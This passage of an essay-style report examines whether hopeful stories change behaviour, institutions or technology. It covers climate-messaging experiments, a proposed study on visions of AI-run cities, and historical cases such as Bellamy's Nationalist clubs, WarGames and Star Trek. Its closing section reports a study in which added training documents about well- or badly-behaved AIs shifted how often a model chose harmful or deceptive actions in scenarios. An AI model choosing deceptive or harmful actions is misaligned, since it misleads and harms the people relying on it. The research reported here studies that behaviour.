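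Almost all of these results concern intentions, which cost nothing. The few studies with real money or effort are less consistent:

- Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-written letter from the future, which in one version came from their own child. The letters made parents feel more for future generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations to an environmental charity.
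- In a study of 1,085 British adults, *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, climate fiction in the form of a video raised donations. As text, it did less for policy support than a factual account.
- In a trial of many different messages and exercises with 59,440 people in 63 countries, writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised support for climate policy by 2.6%. None of the exercises made people do more of the most demanding task, which involved planting trees, and several made them do less.

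The video result is the most encouraging for a film prize. But imagining a future may change people's views more than being shown one. People who wrote to the future became slightly more supportive of climate policy, while people who read a letter from it did not. These were separate experiments with different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the 2018 studies, in which people invented their own utopias, and it would be a reason to prefer Boulding's workshops to Diamandis's trailers.

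Children may respond differently. *Hope or fear?* describes an experiment in which 142 children listened to hopeful or frightening passages from Hannah Gold's novel *The Last Bear*. Their intentions to help the climate fell slightly in both cases.

### What would carry over to AI

*Greens or space invaders* is too limited to show that hopeful stories about AI leave people idle. Its description of a technological city was three sentences long and had no characters, history or institutions. Readers learned that the machines met people's needs, but not who owned the machines, who could switch them off or how anyone had persuaded the owners to share. A novelist would have had to answer some of these questions, and each answer might have given readers something to campaign for.

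The participants also read about robots and advanced computers before most people had used a chatbot. By 2026 many of them will have an employer, school or hospital that uses AI, and they might influence its decisions about that use. But a few companies and governments make the main decisions about the most powerful models, and people may feel even less able to affect those than they did then. The experiments on climate change cannot show which effect is stronger, because someone who wants to help the climate can choose among long-established campaigns and charities and has a fair idea of what each one does.

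A direct test would keep the technology the same and change what people do with it. Some participants would read about a city where experts and AI systems make the decisions and look after everyone. Others would read about a city with the same systems, where residents decide what the AI may do, inspect its work and sometimes vote to remove it. Each city would have two versions, one with unlimited wealth and one with just enough for everybody, because the original study changed wealth and the residents' role at the same time. The researchers would try to make all four versions sound equally friendly. A fifth group would describe an ordinary day instead.

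Half the readers in each group that read about a city would then write about the obstacles to getting from the present to that city. This would test mental contrasting on a society someone else designed, which people may be less likely to compare with the present unprompted. Before reading, everyone would answer questions about their politics and their interest in technology, so that the researchers would not mistake existing enthusiasm for an effect of the reading.

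The study should measure actions that relate to AI and require people to give up money or time. Participants could donate part of a bonus to a group that campaigns on AI, or spend ten minutes writing to their representative about one of the AI bills before Congress. Three months later, the researchers would ask participants whether they had done anything more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% of one group writing a letter and 26% of the other, they would need about 770 people to read about cities run by residents and another 770 to read about cities run by experts.

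If Fernando and colleagues are right about participative efficacy, people who picture a city run by its residents should write more letters, whether or not everyone in the city is rich. If people who picture rich cities write fewer letters regardless of who runs the cities, the promise of abundance is probably part of the problem, and Diamandis would need to reconsider that promise as well as his plots.

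## Whether imagined futures have led to real technologies and institutions

The experiments on imagined societies followed people for a few months at most, and nearly all of them measured intentions. Historical cases cover longer periods and involve a president and several inventors, but we can't test what would have happened in the 1890s without Bellamy's novel.

A claim that a story changed the world is convincing to the extent that it meets four conditions:

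- The story appeared before the decision or the invention.
- The people responsible named it as an influence, preferably at the time.
- Historians can follow a route from the story to the result, such as a club, a meeting or a contract.
- The result was not coming anyway.

Many popular examples show only that a story came before the technology or institution it resembles. An inventor has good reason to say yes when a journalist asks whether *Star Trek* was an inspiration, so a statement made decades later is weak evidence. Showing that the result would not have happened without the story is even harder, because writers often pick up ideas that engineers and reformers are already discussing. A story can still matter if it makes a technology or institution arrive ten years earlier or affects the form it takes.

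### Bellamy's clubs and the town power station

Bellamy's *Looking Backward* is the best historical example of hopeful fiction leading to a real institution, because readers organised around it within about a year of publication. Two Boston journalists, Cyrus Field Willard and Sylvester Baxter, each wanted to start a society to work towards the Boston of 2000 that the novel describes. Bellamy brought them together, and their Nationalist Club opened in January 1889. It was named for national ownership of industry. Bellamy avoided the word "socialism" because he thought it made Americans think of atheism, revolution and "sexual novelties".

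Howard Quint's history *The Forging of American Socialism* counts 158 clubs in 27 states by November 1890, including 65 in California, and 165 clubs by the following February. By 1894 the movement was almost finished. Its members were mostly well-off, and few workers joined. Willard described an unwritten rule in Boston of admitting, as far as possible, men who had succeeded in the competition that the club wanted to abolish.

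The novel described a future society but gave these readers very little to do to bring it about, since the transformation happens while its hero is asleep. Members kept asking for a programme, and Bellamy eventually listed five aims. He wanted longer compulsory schooling, with state support for poor families, and town ownership of heating, lighting and streetcars. The federal government would take over railways, telegraphs, telephones, express companies and newly discovered minerals, and public services would employ another 1.5 million people. Members would also campaign against politicians who kept positions in industry.

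The clubs agreed only on town ownership of utilities, and historians can trace their success on that issue step by step. In 1889 Nationalists around Boston petitioned for a law that would let towns build and run their own gas and electric plants. The state House passed the bill, but the Senate defeated it. The Nationalists tried again the next year, collected more than 13,000 signatures and won after a bitter fight with companies that Bellamy valued at $35 million. About forty municipal electricity companies still operate in Massachusetts.

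Bellamy's novel came first, the petitioners openly took their politics from it, and there were few steps from the book to the clubs to the law. Massachusetts would probably have passed some such law without Bellamy, but perhaps not so soon. Quint notes that labour organisations and strong public feeling also supported the bill, and Birmingham in England had owned its gasworks since the 1870s. The historian John Hope Franklin, quoted in Places Journal's *The Splendor of Our Public and Common Life*, credited the movement's mass appeal with a much wider change: hardly anyone listened to proposals for public control of services before the 1890s, but many local governments were seriously considering them by the end of the decade.

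His influence on national politics is harder to separate from other causes. In 1892 the People's Party, or Populists, called for expanding government powers, and Bellamy's weekly paper described this as "nationalism reduced to a practical proposition", according to Edward Bellamy House's *Talking Politics* (2022). The novelist William Dean Howells thought *Looking Backward* had virtually founded the party. But the farmers behind the party had quarrelled with railways and banks for years before the novel appeared. The party was strongest in western states where the novel had been popular, which may only mean that hard times made people there receptive to both.

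The evidence is clearer for some individuals. Emil Seidel, who became mayor of Milwaukee in 1910 and was the first Socialist to run a large American city, wrote that the novel "finally tossed me headlong" into the cause. Ebenezer Howard helped get it published in England and then developed the idea of the garden city, which his followers put into practice at Letchworth and Welwyn. Baxter became secretary of the commission that created Boston's metropolitan parks. Places Journal gives him much of the credit for winning the political argument, though the landscape architect Charles Eliot is better known for the work.

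These people built parks, baths and power stations, the parts of Bellamy's future that a town or a state could vote for. None of them built his whole society, in which everyone receives equal pay and serves in an industrial army under a single national employer. An extremely successful film about a well-governed society with AI might have a similar effect. It might lead to a rule about the software in hospitals, though it would not produce the whole city it depicts.

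### *WarGames* and computer security

Brin's argument that warnings do more than promises rests partly on *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. Kaplan (2016), in *'WarGames' and Cybersecurity's Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs Reagan's response to the film from interviews and Reagan Library records. The film opened on 3 June 1983, and Reagan watched it at Camp David the next night. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, he described the plot in detail to his advisers and 16 members of Congress. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's senior military officer, whether it could really happen.

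Vessey returned a week later and told Reagan that "the problem is much worse than you think". Fifteen months after that, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, which put the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying service, in charge of protecting government computers. Most accounts of a film's influence lack such specific evidence.

The screenwriters, however, had asked an expert whether their plot was plausible. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, had warned in a 1967 paper that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared network. He reassured the writers that some officers left a line into the military's computer open so that they could work from home at weekends. Ware was also an old friend of Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's answer. The warning had circulated among specialists for 16 years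 before the president encountered it in a film, and they had a reply ready when he asked about it.

The 1984 directive on computer security might have been issued without *WarGames*. The NSA's history of the Cold War does not mention the film in its account of computer security. It dates the Pentagon's Computer Security Center to January 1981, more than two years before the film, and credits the directive to a group of White House staff who were worried about Soviet spying. It mistakenly lists the exposure of the Walker spy ring among their worries, although the FBI did not arrest John Walker until 1985, after Reagan had signed the directive. But other documents support its main point. An internal memo published in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* says that the agency "engineered" the directive. The directive itself, The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated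 Information Systems Security* (1984), continues programmes that began under President Carter.

The film probably sped up a policy that the agency already wanted, but it had little effect on the policy's content. The policy did not last. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to a military spy agency controlling civilian computers, and in 1987 Congress returned that responsibility to a civilian bureau.

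*WarGames* may have had a more lasting effect on criminal law. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) reports that members of Congress watched clips from the film at hearings on the anti-hacking law that later became the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They also had a real case to consider, because in the summer the film came out, the FBI caught a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory.

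### *The Day After* and nuclear arms

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, had a far larger audience, but the case that it changed anything is weaker. Reagan saw it on 10 October 1983, about six weeks before the broadcast, and wrote in his diary that it was very effective and had left him "greatly depressed". Craig (2023) counts the film among the events that led to "a stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a class of nuclear missiles.

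But Reagan went on to write, in the same diary entry quoted by Mental Floss, that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and to see that there was never a nuclear war. Gizmodo takes this to mean that he thought the film had confirmed his existing policy. He had also proposed abolishing the missiles in November 1981, two years before he saw the film, so it could have strengthened his feelings but can hardly have given him the proposal. Granieri argues in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that Reagan had always detested nuclear weapons and built up American forces in order to bargain them away. He attributes the timing of the treaty to Gorbachev's needs and Reagan's political troubles in 1986 and 1987.

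More than 80 million Americans watched the broadcast of *The Day After*, but it did not turn the public against the arms race. Researchers telephoned random national samples before and after the film that evening, and *Before and after the day after* reports that it did not transform opinions about weapons or nuclear war. The one surprise was that support for the president rose slightly. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) disputed the impression from the polls that the film had little effect. They had questioned one set of households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and had asked about other things, such as whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent a war.

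*WarGames* gave a powerful viewer more to act on than *The Day After* did. It prompted a question that a general could answer in a week, and officials already had a plan. *The Day After* made nuclear war vivid to people who already feared it. Many stories about AI catastrophe are closer to *The Day After*, in that they make a danger vivid but give officials little specific to do.

### Science fiction writers and missile defence

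A missile defense program from the Reagan years is also a hopeful example, though perhaps not one that many utopians would choose. Soon after the 1980 election, the science fiction writers Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle gathered dozens of authors and aerospace experts at Niven's house. The group sent the president its ideas on space policy. According to New America, Reagan used language from its reports in the 1983 speech that launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down Soviet missiles with lasers in orbit. Pournelle promised "Mutually Assured Survival" in place of mutually assured destruction.

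This positive vision of technology came first and reached the president almost directly. But the physicist Edward Teller was urging similar schemes on Reagan at the same time, and Reagan was receptive because he wanted to be rid of nuclear weapons. The government spent billions of dollars on a shield that never worked as promised and that critics, including Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, had called technically impossible. Reagan found an attractive future persuasive although no one had shown that engineers could build it, which is what Yudkowsky fears from fictional evidence.

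The same group had better judgement about rockets. It proposed one that could take off and land upright, and the proposal eventually won Vice President Dan Quayle's support for a test vehicle called the DC-X. Elon Musk has credited the DC-X as a predecessor of SpaceX's reusable rockets.

### Films as prototypes

David Kirby, who studies how scientists and film-makers work together, offers a useful explanation of how a fictional device can become a real one. He calls such a device a "diegetic prototype", meaning one that exists inside the world of a story. A real prototype is often unfinished, and its inventor has to explain what it might be good for. A film can show the device working reliably and helping characters who need it. This can make viewers want the device, including some who have money to invest.

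In *Minority Report* (2002), Tom Cruise's character sorts video images by waving his gloved hands in the air. The system came from John Underkoffler, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology researcher who advised the production. He had worked on similar interfaces in the laboratory, and for the film he designed a consistent language of gestures that the actors had to learn. He later co-founded Oblong Industries to build the system for real customers.

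Underkoffler's research on gesture interfaces predated *Minority Report*, but the film gave it a demonstration that no laboratory could have afforded, much as *WarGames* did for Ware's warning. The result was modest, because most people still use a mouse or a touchscreen, which don't tire their arms the way gesturing in the air does.

A fictional prototype can create demand for a technology even when the story is meant as a warning. Kirby found that *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film about virtual reality, increased enthusiasm for developing it. In *Minority Report*, the detective uses the screen to arrest people for crimes they have not committed yet. Customers wanted the screen and could have it without accepting that kind of policing.

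This is awkward for anyone who hopes films will spread good ways of governing AI. A film can show a device working in ten seconds, and an engineer can copy it without the rest of the story. A film could also show a town meeting voting sensibly on what its AI may do, but viewers know the meeting went well because the writer wanted it to. The institutions in a novel are also much harder to copy separately from the story. Emrys's weighted voting, for instance, depends on people who have spent decades learning to argue in a particular way.

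### What *Star Trek* did and did not inspire

Martin Cooper, who led the Motorola team that built the first handheld cellular phone in 1973, has said that his inspiration was the wrist radio worn by the comic-strip detective Dick Tracy, which predates *Star Trek*. He had earlier appeared in a 2005 documentary that linked the mobile phone to Captain Kirk's communicator, the best-known claim about the series' influence. Engineers at Bell Labs had described a cellular telephone network in 1947, and Motorola had made portable radios for soldiers in the Second World War. The mobile phone would have been developed without *Star Trek*, which could have affected its shape at most.

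In Star Trek, a doctor diagnoses patients by waving a small scanner called a medical tricorder over them. In 2012 XPRIZE and the chip company Qualcomm named a contest after it, offering $10 million for a portable device that people could use at home to diagnose a range of conditions. No team had met every requirement by 2017, so the organisers gave the leading team about $2.6 million, far less than the planned first prize. The fiction clearly gave the project its name and some of its appeal, but doctors wanted better portable diagnosis regardless of the show.

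Talking computers are the strongest example that bears on AI. Amazon's executives repeatedly described the ship's computer in *Star Trek* as the model for Alexa, the voice assistant launched in 2014. Google gave an early voice project the code name Majel, after Majel Barrett, the actress who voiced that computer. The products do resemble it, since the user asks a question aloud from anywhere in the room and a calm voice answers. But speech recognition had been a research field since the 1950s, and Apple released Siri before either. *Star Trek* gave engineers a shared idea of what a finished assistant would be like, as Stephenson said a hieroglyph should, but no guidance on who should be allowed to keep recordings of what users say.

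### AI founders and *Black Mirror*

Leaders of AI companies often talk about novels and films, but most of their remarks explain only a choice of words or style. Musk, who co-founded the brain implant company Neuralink in 2016, took the term "neural lace", for a mesh that links a brain to a computer, from Banks's novels. More than ten years before the company was founded, paralysed patients in a university trial had used brain implants to move computer cursors.

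OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called *Her* one of his favourite films. In September 2023 he asked Scarlett Johansson, who plays the AI in the film, to voice ChatGPT, and she declined. When OpenAI demonstrated a new voice system in May 2024, Altman posted the word "her". Johansson complained that one of the voices sounded like hers, and the company withdrew it, saying it belonged to another actress, hired before the company approached Johansson. The film therefore influenced how OpenAI presented its product and perhaps how the product sounded.

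Some claims that *Black Mirror* influenced technology rest on a patent's resemblance to an episode. In 2017, Microsoft applied for a patent on a chatbot that uses a particular person's messages and posts to imitate them. When the patent became news in early 2021, many reports compared it with "Be Right Back", a 2013 episode in which a widow talks to a copy of her dead partner. The striking likeness does not show that the inventors had watched the episode, and a Microsoft manager said the company had no plans to build the product. Counting such patents would not show influence either, unless they became more common after an episode than they would have been without it.

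Eugenia Kuyda's story is better evidence. After her friend Roman Mazurenko died in 2015, she used thousands of his text messages to build a chatbot that answered in his style. *The Verge* reported in 2016 that she saw the *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back" after his death and had mixed feelings about it. She went ahead despite them, and later launched Replika, a companion chatbot. Her company was already making chatbots and she had his messages, so she might have built the Mazurenko chatbot without seeing the episode.

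### Fiction in AI policy work

Some researchers have deliberately brought fiction into policy discussions. Hudson, Finn and Wylie interviewed technologists and writers, held a workshop and analysed almost 100 recent works for their study *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?* They then commissioned six stories, each with a response from an expert, which Slate published in 2019 and 2020.

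They found that fiction was nearly as unclear about AI as policy was. In many of the works, they could not tell where the AI began and ended, how much it decided for itself, or who owned and controlled it, even though an author is free to settle all of this. Legislators have to settle such questions, including whether the hospital, the software company or the doctor who clicked "accept" is responsible when a hospital's AI sends a patient home by mistake. A writer who has to put those people in a scene together will at least notice the question.

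Experts sometimes say that fiction has influenced their thinking. In a response to Paolo Bacigalupi's story about a robot that kills its owner, the legal scholar Ryan Calo said it had shown him a connection in robotics law that had never occurred to him. Legislators consult Calo, but a change in his thinking is still several steps away from a new law.

N Square, which supports new approaches to nuclear disarmament, held a workshop at which policy experts found it almost impossible to imagine a world without the weapons they wanted to abolish. After several years of work with futurists and fiction writers, N Square reorganised itself around a project called Horizon 2045 and commissioned artists and experts to picture such a world. The exercise changed N Square's own work, but it has not led any government to give up a warhead.

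Backcasting, which Boulding used in her workshops on disarmament, requires more discipline than a story does. Suppose a group wants every patient in 2045 to be able to challenge a decision that an AI made about their treatment. By about 2040, hospitals would need staff to hear the challenges, and those staff would need records of how each decision was made. A law requiring the records might have to pass by 2032, and one hospital could start testing the record-keeping now. Each step gives somebody a task, which Bellamy's novel did not do for its readers.

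Köves and colleagues tried the method with AI experts in 2025. According to Vicsek and Pinter's summary, the experts envisioned "entangled AI", in which the technology is closely bound up with well-being, nature and justice. This vision is richer than the smart homes that the students in Budapest described, and it starts from what AI should do for a society. It is also rather abstract, and a company could agree with it without changing a product. The experts chose this future among themselves. Vicsek and Pinter want such visions to reach schools, film-makers and public debate so that other people have a chance to object.

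There is no documented case of a hopeful novel or film shaping an AI law, regulator or treaty. The closest is a non-binding resolution on robots that the European Parliament passed in February 2017. Its opening lines mention Frankenstein's monster, the Golem and Čapek's robots, and it treats Asimov's laws as addressed to the people who design and operate robots. None of these is a hopeful picture of a society. Parliament also asked the European Commission to consider a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but the AI Act of 2024 does not include one.

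Some of fiction's influence may have gone unrecorded. An inventor who mentions *Star Trek* has a good anecdote, but an official who admitted taking a licensing scheme from a novel would invite ridicule, so the historical record probably exaggerates fiction's effect on gadgets and understates its effect on laws. AI regulation is also young, but Massachusetts passed its utilities law within a few years of *Looking Backward*, and by then readers had founded more than 150 clubs. No story about a good future with AI has a club of comparable ambition.

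### Stories as training data

A hopeful story could also affect AI without persuading any human reader, by becoming part of a model's training data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, adding documents about well-behaved AIs to the training data of some and documents about badly behaved AIs to that of others. They then had each version choose between a well-behaved action and a harmful or deceptive one in each scenario. The standard version chose the harmful or deceptive action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs. Extra documents about bad behaviour made the choices worse. Later training to turn the models into helpful assistants reduced these differences but did not remove them.

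This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than historians have for films, since the researchers controlled what each model read. It supports Diamandis's worry about villains in the training data but gives much less support to his contest, because an AI wrote the extra documents in bulk, and a company can produce millions more without paying for trailers. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and choosing the right answer in a described scenario is easier than behaving well over days of real work. If the method also works in larger models, the content of the stories will matter a great deal.
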